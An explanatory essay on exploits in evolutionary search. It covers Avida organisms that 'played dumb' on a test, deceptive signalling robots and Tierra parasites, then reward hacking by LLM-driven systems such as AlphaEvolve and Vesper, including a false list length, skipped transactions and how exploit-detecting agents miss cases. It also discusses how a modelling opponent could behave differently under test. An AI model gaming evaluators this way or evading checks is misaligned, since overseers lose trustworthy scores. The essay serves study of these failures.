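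When people call a result an "exploit", they are therefore judging what somebody wanted as well as describing how a candidate earned its score. Cully's team watched the gait and let its score stand, so by the earlier definition the score contained no error. People can make this judgement after seeing the result, as Cully's team did, having had no opinion about elbow walking until then.

In another experiment with MAP-Elites, researchers wanted a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. In a follow-up they disabled the gripper so that it could neither open nor close, and expected the arm only to push the box around. The algorithm found a way to hit the box so that the box forced the gripper open and lodged inside, which let the arm carry it. Lehman and colleagues say that this undermined the experimenters' intent, and group it with stories about bugs. This case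 is harder to classify, though, because the same behavior would be useful in a robot that had to keep working with a broken gripper.

Laura Grabowski and colleagues got a result similar to Ellefsen's when they evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients. The organisms lost points for stepping off the trail and could not sense where it ended, so the researchers expected even the best of them to go one step too far. In one run, an organism got a perfect score by counting its steps and stopping at the end. A fixed count works only for a trail of that length, just as alternate eating works only for alternating food. Ellefsen's team changed its test because the networks had avoided the learning it was meant to produce. Grabowski's team was studying how organisms come to navigate, so it published the step-counter as a case study of one way to do that.

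## Evolved behaviour that looks like deception

Like Ellefsen's networks, some organisms in Avida evolved to exploit a test that never varied. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's designers, discovered this when he tried to stop a population from getting faster.

Ofria was studying how Avida's self-copying programs, called organisms, cope with high mutation rates. At such rates an organism can succeed by copying itself quickly, or by being robust, so that most mutations do its offspring little harm. In a Caltech news article about similar Avida research, the researcher Claus Wilke says that organisms can trade speed for robustness. Ofria wanted to study robustness separately, so he needed to keep speed constant.

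### A test with the same numbers every time

Lehman and colleagues describe how Ofria tried to stop organisms from gaining speed by performing logical tasks on the numbers they read in. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and ran the mutant in an isolated test environment to measure how fast it copied itself. The system removed the mutant if it was faster than its parent and otherwise left it in the population.

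Replication rates stayed flat at first, as Ofria expected, and then began to rise. He eventually found that the test environment gave every organism the same input numbers. Evolution had produced organisms that stopped copying themselves when they received those numbers.

Selection alone can explain this behaviour. Most mutants copied themselves no faster than their parents, so the system kept them. Some performed a new task on whatever numbers they read, which made them faster in the test too, so the system removed them. A few performed a task in the live population, where the numbers were random, but stopped copying when they read the test's numbers. The system kept these because their measured rate was zero, even though they copied themselves faster than their competitors in the live population. They were the only fast variants that the system did not remove, and their descendants took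 over.

The flat period may have occurred because the stopping response had to evolve before any gain in speed. The system immediately removed any mutant that gained speed without the stopping response. A mutant that gained only the stopping response lost almost nothing, because the test's numbers would rarely appear in the live population, so its lineage could survive by chance. Any later gain in speed in that lineage would then pass the test, because the organism stopped during the test however fast it was elsewhere. Lehman and colleagues do not report the order of the changes.

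If the system measured parents in the same test environment, it may even have preserved the response. A parent that stopped copying itself in the test would have a measured copying rate of zero, so the system would remove any offspring that lost the response and copied itself there.

### Random numbers and partial performance

Ofria next gave the test environment random inputs, drawn in the same way as those in the live population. This helped, because responding to particular numbers no longer protected fast organisms. But replication rates kept rising, because organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up replication.

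An organism can perform a task only some of the time without its own source of randomness, because its inputs are already random. If it performs the task only when a certain input is odd, for example, it does so about half the time. The test removes such a mutant only if it happens to perform the task there. Organisms that always perform the task are always removed, and those that never perform it get through but gain no speed, so the only fast organisms left are those that perform it some of the time.

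Suppose the test removes half of a lineage's members and the rest then grow 10% faster per generation than an ordinary lineage. After seven generations, the survivors have grown by a factor of 1.1^7, or about 1.95, relative to the ordinary lineage, which almost makes up for the loss. The table extends this example by assuming that performing the task every time gives a 20% advantage and that the advantage is proportional to how often the task is performed. It does not include later tests.

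| How often the organism performs the task | Chance of passing the test | Growth advantage per generation | Generations needed to make up the loss | Average size after 50 generations, relative to an ordinary lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 2% | 5 | 2.4 times |
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 7 | 59 times |
| 90% | 10% | 18% | 14 | 390 times |
| 100% | 0% | 20% | never | 0 |

In this example the test does little to limit speed in the long run, because a few survivors are enough to start a fast lineage.

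Later tests reduce the benefit of the trick. If each new mutation triggers another test that removes half of the mutants, a lineage with a 10% advantage spreads only while fewer than about 18% of its offspring carry a new mutation. That limit could matter in a study of high mutation rates. But 10% is a modest advantage for Avida, where the simplest task in the experiment by Lenski and colleagues doubled a program's speed. With a 50% advantage, the limit rises to about 67%.

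Ofria finally stopped the gains by measuring speed in the live population. The system tracked replication rates along each lineage and removed any running organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. A variant could pass the earlier tests because the system measured it at one time and it gained its advantage at others. Under the new rule, an organism could gain an advantage only by copying itself faster where the system was measuring it.

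### What the organisms contained

Lehman and colleagues call this story "Learning to Play Dumb on the Test" and compare the organisms' behaviour to playing dead in front of a predator. The parts of an Avida organism are much simpler than that comparison suggests. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) describes an organism's virtual processor as having three registers that each hold a number, two stacks that store more numbers, and buffers for input and output. The organism's code can include "if" instructions, which run the next instruction only when some condition holds. A number in a register, a comparison and an instruction that skips the copying code would be enough to stop replication for certain inputs.

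The organism therefore responded to certain inputs in a particular way. It did not need to represent a test, an experimenter or a purpose, and nothing in its situation would have led it to. No organism learned from failing the test, because the system removed those that failed. Ofria's set-up linked those inputs to removal, and the genomes came to fit that link because he had removed the ones that did not.

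Biologists often define deception by its effects. Mitri (2009), in *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, describes signals as deceptive when receivers end up worse off for having perceived them. One of her examples is the great tit, which gives false alarm calls to scare other birds away from crowded food. Ofria's organisms come close to deception in this sense, since the test's readings misled him and the organisms benefited. Intentional deception, in the working sense of intent, would also require the organism to stop copying because its model of the test predicted that copying there would lead to its removal.

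Three kinds of evidence could help to tell these apart:

- **A change to the test.** An organism with a model of the test might adjust the first time it met a new version. An organism with a fixed response would keep giving it, and the population would adapt only after new mutations had appeared and spread.
- **The old test numbers in the live population.** With no test to pass, stopping would only cost the organism offspring. An organism with a fixed response would stop anyway. One that could tell from other signs that no test was running would have a reason to continue.
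- **The code itself.** Researchers can remove instructions one at a time, as Lenski's team did with the first program to perform EQU, and see which ones the behaviour needs. A comparison and a skipped copying loop would point to a simple response. Code that worked out the consequences of copying and chose accordingly would point to a model.

Ofria's change to random inputs was a rough version of the first test. It helped, which fits the idea that the organisms were responding to the old numbers. Organisms that performed the task part of the time evolved afterwards. The collection does not report how many generations this took, and it includes no measurements or genome analysis. The case against intent therefore rests mainly on what is known about Avida's organisms and how the system removed them. Evolutionary history alone cannot settle the question, because selection also shaped the ancestors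 of animals with real foresight.

### Robots with blue lights

Ofria's test changed only when he changed it, but in other experiments the misled party evolves too. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, evolved simulated robots that looked for food in groups of ten. The arena was three metres square and contained a food source and a poison source. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only from very close, by sensing the colour of the paper underneath. Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison. It could also turn on a blue light that other robots could see. Using the light carried no penalty, but at most eight robots could feed at once, so a robot that attracted others to the food could lose its place.

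The researchers varied whether the robots in a group were genetically identical or unrelated, and whether selection favoured the best individuals or the best groups. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times for 500 generations. When the robots were identical and selection favoured the best groups, their blue light became useful to all of them. In 12 runs, the robots tended to light up near the food, and others approached the light. In the other eight, they tended to light up near the poison, and in seven of those the others avoided the light, so it served as an honest warning.

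Unrelated robots that competed as individuals instead tended to light up far from the food, yet in 17 of 20 runs other robots were still attracted to blue light. These groups did worse than groups whose lights the researchers had disabled, by 4.7% according to Mitri's thesis. The 2007 paper calls this signalling strategy "deceptive", while the thesis, reporting the same result, says only that the signalling reduced performance.

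Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, traced how robots evolved to signal less near food. In the first generations the robots flashed at random. Once they had evolved to find the food and stay there, more of the blue light they gave off was near it. Robots that approached blue light found food sooner, and selection favoured them. Lighting up near the food then became a disadvantage because it drew competitors, so selection favoured robots that used their lights less, especially there. After generation 52, robots were much less likely to light up near the food than near the poison.

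In the 2009 experiment, robots reduced their use of the light overall and reduced it most at the food, so much of the misleading pattern came from robots going dark where a light would have been informative. Lehman and colleagues give a more dramatic account, in which some competing robots evolved to signal at the poison once others had come to treat blue light as a sign of food. The title of National Geographic's *Robots evolve to deceive one another* also reflects the stronger reading.

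The behaviour required only a simple control system. The one in the 2007 robots had ten inputs, three outputs and one weighted connection from each input to each output. Two inputs came from the food and poison sensors, and eight measured the red and blue light in four directions. Two outputs drove the tracks, and the third turned on the blue light if its total input was above zero. A strong enough negative weight between the food sensor and the light would turn the light off at the food. A mutation could change that weight without any information about what other robots would do. Each robot had a brief memory, because the food and poison signals took a second or two to fade after it left, but it had no inputs for the other robots' scores or plans.

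The robots' response to the lights was also evolving, which limited how far the suppression went. As blue light became a poorer guide to food, the robots became less attracted to it. Lighting up at the food then drew fewer competitors, so selection against it weakened. The light never became completely uninformative. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never lit up near the food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time they were there.

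Lehman and colleagues add that some robots still lit up after finding food but hid the light by driving behind the food source. They credit this to a personal communication, and the 2009 paper does not mention it, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the changes in how robots used the light. Selection could produce this behaviour in much the same way. If feeding robots differ in where they stop, those whose lights are harder to see will have fewer competitors, whether or not anything in them represents being seen.

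### Parasites in Tierra

Thomas Ray created a system called Tierra around 1990. It has no fitness function. Programs share a block of memory and take turns using the processor, and those that make more copies of themselves become more common. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray describes starting runs with a single program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself.

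Programs in Tierra locate code by searching for patterns. The ancestor marks its end with the pattern 1110 and its copying code with 1100. To start copying, it searches for 1100 and runs the code that follows. Programs cannot write over each other's memory, but they can read and run each other's code.

A single-bit mutation could make the ancestor produce a parasite. If the mutation changed the copying code's marker from 1100 to 1110, the program identified that point as its own end. It then calculated its length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and copied only those 45 into its offspring. The offspring had no copying code, so it could not reproduce alone. But its search for the missing marker could reach a neighbour with intact copying code. It ran that code on its own processor, which held the parasite's location and length, so the code copied the parasite. The shorter program also had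 fewer instructions to copy. The ancestor's descendants took about 400,000 instructions to fill the memory, and parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

The parasite ran the same search as its ancestor, and the nearest matching pattern happened to be in another program, so it did not need to detect or represent a host. It was not an exploit in the sense of the earlier cases, because Tierra gave no score that could differ from merit. Ray had hoped that programs would evolve ways to interact, but he told Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine, that he "had no idea" so many types would appear.

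Hosts could evolve in response. Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the 45-instruction parasite, which soon died out when Ray placed it between two of them. Other programs, which Ray called hyper-parasites, exploited the parasite. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying code, the code did not return control to the parasite. It loaded the hyper-parasite's own location and length into the parasite's processor, which from then on made copies of the hyper-parasite. The code changed two numbers in the processor's registers, and selection kept it because it produced more copies, although the effect resembles planting a false belief.

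Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction, and programs that could reproduce only beside similar neighbours replaced them. Cheaters of 27 instructions then settled between these neighbours and captured control of execution as it passed from one to the next. Resistance to parasites did not always last. Ray tested 15 parasites of 51 instructions against a resistant host. Fourteen failed to invade, and the other, which differed from the original parasite by a single insertion, persisted alongside the host.

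## Patches, noise and tests outside the simulator

A designer who finds an exploit usually fixes the error behind it and runs the search again. In some of the cases that Lehman and colleagues collected, one fix was enough, but in others a new exploit followed.

| Case | Correction | What evolved next | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's falling creatures | Let each creature settle before scoring it | Real locomotion | One correction was enough |
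| NERO's wall-climbing robots | Fix the game engine's bug | Robots that walked around walls | One correction was enough |
| Ellefsen's food-choosing networks | Present the objects in random order | No further exploit reported | One correction was enough |
| Krčah's towers | Score the height of the lowest block | Poles that kicked up their feet and fell on their heads | No further correction reported |
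| Ofria's Avida organisms | Use random numbers in the test | Organisms that performed tasks only some of the time | A second correction, tracking speed along each lineage, worked |
| Punch's carbon atoms | Forbid overlapping atoms | Arrangements that broke another physical law | The physicists left the project |

The table cannot show how many rounds of fixes are typical. Lehman and colleagues point out that papers conventionally report only the final, successful experiments, so many corrections are never published. On the other hand, bugs that took several attempts to fix make better stories, so they may be overrepresented in a collection chosen for good stories.

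### Why another exploit can follow

A genetic algorithm keeps no record of its designer's corrections. After each one, it makes the same kinds of random change and ranks candidates by the new score. The correction lowers the score of some designs, and the population then evolves toward whatever other high-scoring designs its mutations happen to reach.

After a patch, evolution need not move to the next highest-scoring solution. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers on small physical robots with two wheels and two light sensors, to see whether evolution would find a well-known way of steering towards a light. Some robots spun towards the light in loops, and others backed into it. The researchers found that an extremely large share of the possible controllers made a robot spin, while only a tiny share produced the well-known method, which needed a delicate balance. Spinning was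 a legitimate solution, and it coped better with differences between robots. Similarly, an exploit that many designs share is easier for evolution to find than a rarer one that scores higher.

A correction can expose an existing exploit or create a new one. The flaw behind Punch's second set of impossible arrangements was probably in the energy model from the start, hidden because stacking every atom on one point scored better. Krčah's correction created an exploit. Under his original rule, a creature gained nothing by falling on its head, because that only lowered its centre of gravity. The kick became worthwhile when he started measuring the height of the block that had been lowest at the start.

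The number of rounds also depends on how well legitimate designs score, because an error that adds only a few points does not matter if legitimate designs easily beat it. Krčah's legitimate jumpers rose only about 7 cm, so an exploit did not need to score high to win. Feldt's braking programs had a different outcome. After his correction, he reported neither a further exploit nor a fully reliable program.

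### How much noise a simulator needs

Designers can correct an exploit only after someone notices it, but they can add noise to a simulator to try to keep undiscovered exploits from raising fitness scores. Roboticists have studied this method closely because they often evolve a controller in simulation and then load it onto a real robot. The loss of performance that can follow is called the reality gap. In 1992 the roboticist Rodney Brooks thought it nearly certain that programs that worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones.

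In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested how the amount of noise in a simulation affects the gap between simulated and real behaviour. They used the Khepera, a cylindrical robot 5.8 cm across with two wheels and eight infrared sensors. They measured how its sensors and motors behaved, fitted a mathematical model to the measurements, and evolved small neural networks to control the simulated robot. One task was to cover as much ground as possible without hitting anything in a 50 cm square arena with four cardboard cylinders. The other was to drive towards a desk lamp.

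They ran each task with no noise, with as much random noise as they had measured on the real robot, and with twice that much. They did five runs of each combination, for a total of 30. They then loaded the evolved networks onto the real robot and scored each one out of ten, once for the quality of its behaviour in simulation and once for how closely its real behaviour matched the simulated version.

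| Noise in the simulator | Avoiding obstacles: quality | Avoiding obstacles: match | Seeking light: quality | Seeking light: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Realistic noise gave the best match on both tasks. Across the two tasks combined, the average match score was 7.9 with realistic noise, 5.9 with no noise and 6.1 with double the realistic noise. These differences are roughly two and a half to three times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance variation between runs. But the researchers scored the matches themselves, by eye, so their expectations may have influenced the results.

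A network can evolve to depend on the wrong amount of noise. One controller that evolved without noise circled the arena by turning exactly 90 degrees each time, which worked because the simulated robot always responded identically to the same situation. The real robot's turns were never exactly 90 degrees, so it could not settle into the loop, and it hit objects because its network was blind on one side.

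The other controller evolved with double noise and steered towards the lamp using one light sensor on each side. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors were lit too weakly to drive the wheels. In the simulator, the extra noise occasionally pushed both readings over the threshold, and the robot moved forward. The real robot had too little noise for this, so it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed away into the wall. The controller scored 7 for quality and 2 for match, the lowest match score of all 30.

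### Jakobi's rule

The double-noise controller could rely on the noise because it was there in every trial. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, concluded that a simulator should vary from one trial to the next, and not only within each trial. He proposed three steps:

1. Choose the few interactions between robot and world that the task needs, and model them.
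2. Identify everything else in the simulator that a controller could use but that has no basis in reality, and vary it so much between trials that no controller can rely on it.
3. Vary the modelled interactions slightly between trials too, because the model of them will never be exact.

Varying a simulator quirk between trials can remove the advantage of exploiting it. Suppose a controller that uses no exploit scores 80 points in every trial, while one that exploits the quirk scores 100 when the quirk is present and 20 when it is not. If the quirk is always present, the exploiting controller scores higher. If the quirk varies between trials, the exploiting controller averages more than 80 only if the quirk is present in more than 75% of them.

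Averaging over trials gives much less protection against an error that earns a very large score. An exploit that earns 1,000 points in one trial out of ten and nothing in the rest averages 100, so it still wins if other solutions average less than that. Jakobi's fitness functions avoided this problem because they were based on distance, with a fixed bonus in one case, so no single trial could earn a very large score.

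Jakobi tested the rule on a Khepera robot that had to drive down a corridor, pass a light on one side, and turn towards that side at a T-junction. His simulator represented the junction by moving the robot from one straight corridor into the middle of another. Wherever this differed from a real junction, the simulator varied the sensor readings from trial to trial. It also varied the robot's starting angle and the corridor's length and width, with widths between 13 and 23 cm. Evolution took about four hours, compared with an estimated 17 months on a real robot. The evolved network then made the correct turn in all 60 trials on a real Khepera, including 20 in a corridor 11 cm wide, narrower than any in the simulator.

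His second test used a camera-carrying robot that had to approach a white triangle and ignore a white square while lamps flashed overhead. The evolved network succeeded in 195 of 200 trials. Controllers that an earlier team had evolved directly on this robot for a similar task were about 80% reliable under particular lighting and failed completely under the flashing lamps. A search can also exploit regularities in the physical world that the designer never meant it to use, in this case the laboratory's usual lighting.

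Jakobi acknowledges that too much variation can make the task so hard that no reliable controller evolves. In the triangle task, this happened in run after run until he changed the type of network. He also acknowledges that the hardest part is identifying which features of the simulator have no basis in reality, since they are often accidental by-products of how it was written. The rule therefore protects against errors the designer suspects, even if the designer doesn't know how a candidate might use them. Sims could have varied the length of his time step if he had suspected it was a source of error, but varying the friction and starting positions would not have stopped the twitching swimmers.

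Ofria's random test numbers also varied from trial to trial, yet organisms still passed by performing tasks only some of the time. His system tested each mutant once and never retested it. Jakobi's program gave each Khepera network ten trials per evaluation and rescored both parents each time they produced offspring. An organism that passes a test half the time would pass ten independent tests about once in a thousand attempts.

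Researchers who train robots by reinforcement learning now use a similar method, which they call domain randomization.

### Tests on the physical robot

Evolving on a real robot avoids simulator errors but is slow. Jakobi cites an experiment in which a Khepera robot took 65 hours to evolve collision-free movement over 100 generations. A common compromise is to evolve in simulation first and finish on the robot. Jakobi and colleagues describe earlier controllers that transferred badly from simulation but succeeded after a few more generations in the real world. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* concludes that this hybrid approach may offer the best balance of speed and accuracy, although it reduces the mismatch between simulation and reality without eliminating it.

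*The Transferability Approach* (2013), by Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux, describes a way to use physical tests during the search. They argued that the controllers with the highest simulated scores often rely on effects that the simulator models badly. Their search therefore aimed for both a high score and a small difference between simulated and real behaviour. The program tested only a few candidates on the robot and used the results to estimate this difference for the others. On a wheeled robot and a four-legged one, the method found controllers that worked well in reality after only about ten physical experiments.

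The estimate becomes part of the evaluator, so a candidate could also benefit from an error in it. Further physical tests during the run can correct such errors. This is easier than making the whole simulator accurate, because the estimate only has to be right about the candidates that the search currently favours.

After the evolutionary search had ended, Cully, Mouret and colleagues had their damaged robot try some of its evolved gaits in the real world until it found one that still worked. The simulator only had to supply a varied set of gaits that included a good one, and it did not have to identify the best.

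### Watching the winners

The easiest check is to look at the best candidates regularly, as Lehman and colleagues advise. A run of Sims's system produces about 67 hours of simulated movement, but a person could watch the 60 survivors of its last generation in ten minutes. This is efficient because selection spreads a successful exploit through the population, and the exploit is likely to be among the top scorers. Krčah understood his tenfold improvement once he watched the creatures fall over, and Moriarty and Miikkulainen found their disabled motor by watching the robot arm.

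Watching an evolved solution does not reveal an exploit that looks like success. Ellefsen's networks ate the right food, and Thompson's circuit gave the right answers. The researchers learned how each one worked only by looking inside it or changing its conditions. Viewers also need to know what a good solution looks like. The team evolving layouts of underground rock was delighted with its scores until an expert saw the layouts. Viewers can also suspect a correct solution of being an exploit, as Hodjat's team did with a set of rules.

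If a designer deletes the winners that visibly exploit a bug and lets the run continue, the survivors will include candidates that solve the task as intended and candidates whose exploits are hard to see, and both will have offspring. Ofria's first test had much the same effect on his fast organisms. Correcting the evaluator and starting again avoids this, because the exploit then no longer raises fitness, whether or not anyone can see it.

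### Defences against an opponent that models them

All the searches in these cases were blind, so the cases do not show how well the same defences would work against an opponent that used a model of the evaluator to choose its actions.

Correcting the underlying error should work equally well against evolved and planned exploits. If a simulator conserves energy, twitching gains nothing in either case. Ofria's lineage tracking has the same strength, because even an organism that understood the rule perfectly could not have gained from speed undetected.

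Some protections work only because an exploit is hard to find by chance. In the earlier example, the one-parent algorithm needed over a million evaluations on average to find an exploit that required 20 exact settings and gave no partial credit. An opponent that could work out the settings from the evaluator's code would need only one evaluation. Removing partial credit, or leaving a rare bug in place because no run has ever triggered it, therefore protects only against blind search.

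Jakobi's rule of varying features from trial to trial gives partial protection against exploits. A candidate can't rely on a feature that keeps changing, however much information it has about the simulator. But a candidate that could detect the current conditions during a trial might use a different exploit for each version. Jakobi's T-maze networks had little capacity for this, with ten neurons and enough memory to recall which side a light had been on.

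A physical test is reliable as long as the candidate behaves the same way in the test as it does later. Even blind selection can produce candidates that don't, such as the organisms that stopped copying themselves when they read Ofria's test numbers. Each such response had to arise by mutation and then survive. An opponent that could model its situation could look for any sign that it was being tested and act on it the first time.

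Watching the winners is probably the check that would lose the most effectiveness against an opponent that could predict what a viewer would notice, because the opponent would have a reason to avoid it. Blind search produces absurd-looking exploits, such as poles that fall on their heads, because looking absurd doesn't lower a candidate's fitness.

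## Evolutionary search when a language model writes the variants

Sims's program altered its creatures with a random number generator. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, instead uses a large language model to rewrite candidate computer programs that have already scored well. OpenEvolve and several other open-source systems work the same way.

### What changes in the loop

According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a user of AlphaEvolve supplies a problem description, a starting program and an evaluation function. The description is in ordinary language and becomes part of the model's prompt. The starting program is usually naive. AlphaEvolve can run the evaluation function but not edit it.

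*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which the system shows a language model some of the better-scoring programs and the model writes altered versions. The evaluator runs and scores each new program, and the best become parents in the next round. Selection still acts only on the score, as in a genetic algorithm.

Variation, however, is no longer blind. The model sees the task description and some high-scoring programs, and its training on human code gives it some basis for guessing which changes will help. In an experiment by Georgiev and colleagues, adding information to the prompt made a large difference. They asked AlphaEvolve for small Nikodym sets, a kind of point set in finite geometry, and it found only sets larger than the smallest known. They then reran the experiment with a prompt saying that a certain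 smaller size was possible, which would have had no effect on random mutation. AlphaEvolve immediately found smaller sets and eventually matched that size.

When changes are better informed, the search needs fewer of them. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, used millions of model outputs, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands. But the evaluator may still be run a huge number of times. In the mode that Georgiev and colleagues used for most of their problems, each candidate is itself a search program. It runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, tests perhaps millions of objects, and receives the score of the best one it finds. If one object in a million triggers a numerical fault, the random search inside a model-written program that tries ten million will almost certainly find it.

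### Exploits in AlphaEvolve experiments

Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve sometimes found loopholes instead of solutions. Some arose because the evaluator checked a condition, such as a function being positive everywhere, at only a limited number of points. Others arose because the evaluator relied on answers from cheap language models.

One case came from the first problem they attempted, which concerns how much a function must overlap with shifted copies of itself. The evaluator shifts a copy of the function by every distance from 0 to 1, finds the smallest overlap, and divides it by the square of the area under the function. Mathematicians had found a function that scores about 0.37 and had proved that none can score above 0.411. When the team let the model propose any function, it always ended up proposing a highly irregular one that exploited the evaluator's numerical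 integration and got an impossibly high score.

An invented example shows how a calculation on a grid can go this wrong. A function consists of 201 spikes spaced 0.01 apart, each 0.001 wide with an area of 1. If the evaluator tests only shifts that are multiples of 0.01, the spikes line up every time and the function scores 2.5. At a shift of 0.005 no spikes overlap, so the true score is zero. Halving the width of the spikes would double the false score, so a search could improve this exploit step by step.

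Georgiev and colleagues say they would allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width if they tried the problem again. As one copy of such a function shifts past another, their overlap changes linearly between multiples of the step width. The smallest overlap therefore occurs at one of those multiples, and an evaluator that checks only them gets the exact answer. They used this restriction on several related problems and improved the best known results. For some other problems they checked the results by a second method, such as recalculating the areas of overlapping triangles by dense sampling or, in one case, having a proof written in a form that a computer could verify.

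Bäuerle and colleagues studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. They call reward hacking, or raising the score without making progress on the task, "a frequent failure pattern", though they give no count. One participant described a program that defined its own type of list and changed what "length" meant for it.

This trick works because Python's length function calls a method belonging to the list, and a program can define its own kind of list whose method returns a false length. If the evaluator rewards long lists, a list of ten items can score as if it had a thousand. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluator, but here the evaluator runs code that the candidate supplied, much as GenProg's patched PHP interpreters ran the script that tested them. An evaluator could avoid the problem by copying the items into an ordinary list before counting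 them.

Blind variation would be very unlikely to find an exploit like this. The program needs a new class, a method with exactly the right name, a false return value, and a line that returns an object of that class, and none of these raises the fitness score without the others. A language model can write them all in one edit, because Python programmers often define classes of this form. If one edit in a thousand contained the trick, a run of 2,500 edits would have a 92% chance of including it.

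The AlphaEvolve team built a critique agent, a language model that looks for known kinds of loophole in an experiment's set-up before the run starts. Bäuerle and colleagues found it effective against common loopholes, but new exploits still often emerged during the runs. The mathematicians typically started a short run, watched what it produced, corrected the set-up and started again.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues used AlphaEvolve at Google DeepMind to search for prompts that test a model's safeguards. In early runs, some prompts became so long that they crashed the servers running the model, and the evaluator counted a missing response as a success. The team calls this "(unintentional)" reward hacking. GenProg's comparison code had the same flaw, since it gave a perfect score for a missing file. The team reduced the problem by changing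 the metric to count a missing response as a failure.

Luck alone also caused some errors. In a search through about 2,500 designs for a small classifier, a design's score depended partly on the random numbers used to start its training. The researchers believe a large early gain came from favourable starts, and the final designs improved less on new data than their scores had suggested. Training each design from several starting points reduced this noise.

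### A schedule with three transactions

The best-documented exploit comes from *Evolution or Illusion* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), which tested three open evolutionary systems, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, on five tasks, with gpt-5-mini writing the programs. Each system ran 40 times on each task, for 200 steps per run.

One task was to schedule database transactions so that they finish as early as possible. The evaluator tested each program on three workloads of 100 transactions and computed

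score = 1,000,000 / (1 + finishing time)

The evaluator checked that no transaction appeared twice in a schedule but not that every transaction appeared. The best complete schedules took 227 units of time and scored 4,386. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction from each workload and skipped the other 99, so its schedules took 46 units of time and scored 21,277.

This evaluator rewards leaving out even some of the work, because a shorter schedule finishes sooner. OpenEvolve's best program dropped about 45 transactions from one workload and scored 4,973, more than any complete schedule. The search could therefore reach the extreme exploit gradually or in one edit.

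Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the one-transaction schedule, so a random sample of three runs would have had a 15% chance of including it. Papers in this field usually report one to three runs, so a benchmark can contain such a fault for some time before anyone notices. Once a run finds the fault, it can also determine which method ranks first. AdaEvolve ranked first on this task with 40 runs, although its winning program did 1% of the work.

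### How one inflated score takes over

An exploit does the most damage when the system chooses parents. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) studied this in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, using a system called Vesper. Vesper starts a coding agent, a language model that can read files, run programs and correct its own mistakes, instead of calling a model once per edit. They tested it on the standard problem of placing 26 circles in a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. The best human solution scores 2.634, and AlphaEvolve reached 2.6358.

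Vesper keeps five separate populations, called islands, with at most five programs each. For 70% of new candidates it takes a parent from the top 20% of an island, and for the rest it takes one from the bottom 80%. The top 20% of five programs is a single program, so if a program with an exploit has the highest score on its island, it becomes the parent of 70% of the island's new candidates. If its offspring all inherit the exploit and replace the lowest scorers, all five programs on the island will contain the exploit after an average of about five more candidates there. After every 50 candidates, Vesper also copies the top programs to neighbouring islands, which can spread the exploit to the other populations.

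The models then receive the exploit as the program to improve, so later versions can reuse it without discovering it again. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) re-examined their runs in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* and found that in the worst run on the scheduling task, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the exploit's score.

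### A second agent that reads the code

Vesper uses a separate agent to read each candidate's code after scoring and judge whether the program solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Programs the agent flags cannot become parents. Ishibashi and colleagues ran the system with and without this check, twice in each condition, and with two models writing the programs.

| Model writing the programs | Access to past attempts | Candidates per run | Flagged as exploits | Best score with the check | Best valid score without it |
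|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | No | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | Yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | No | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

The first two numerical columns are averages over two runs with the check on. The paper's text gives a slightly different figure for the first condition, 29 of 352 flagged, or 8.2%.

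Without the check, the highest scores from gpt-5.2-codex exceeded ten billion. To find the best valid score in those runs, Ishibashi and colleagues discarded everything above 3. This discards no valid packing, because the circles cannot cover more than the whole square, which limits the sum of 26 radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88. The cut-off is very easy to apply, but it would miss an exploit with a believable score such as 2.64.

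Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that the check improved the search with gpt-5.2-codex, but in their own results the best valid score was the same with and without the check in one condition and lower with it in the other. With gpt-5.1-codex-mini, the check used part of a fixed budget without finding anything, and the scores were lower. Two runs per condition are too few to say much about such small differences. The check did ensure that the top reported score was possible.

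The paper doesn't report how many exploits the second agent missed or how many legitimate programs it flagged. The agent flagged about 236 candidates over the four checked runs with gpt-5.2-codex, and no impossible score remained in any of them, so it probably missed few of the crudest exploits. It would need to catch nearly all of them, since one miss can be enough for a takeover. If an agent catches 95% of exploits and a run produces 30, the chance that at least one gets through is 79%. It is harder to tell from these results how many exploits with plausible scores the agent missed, and any it did miss can still reproduce.

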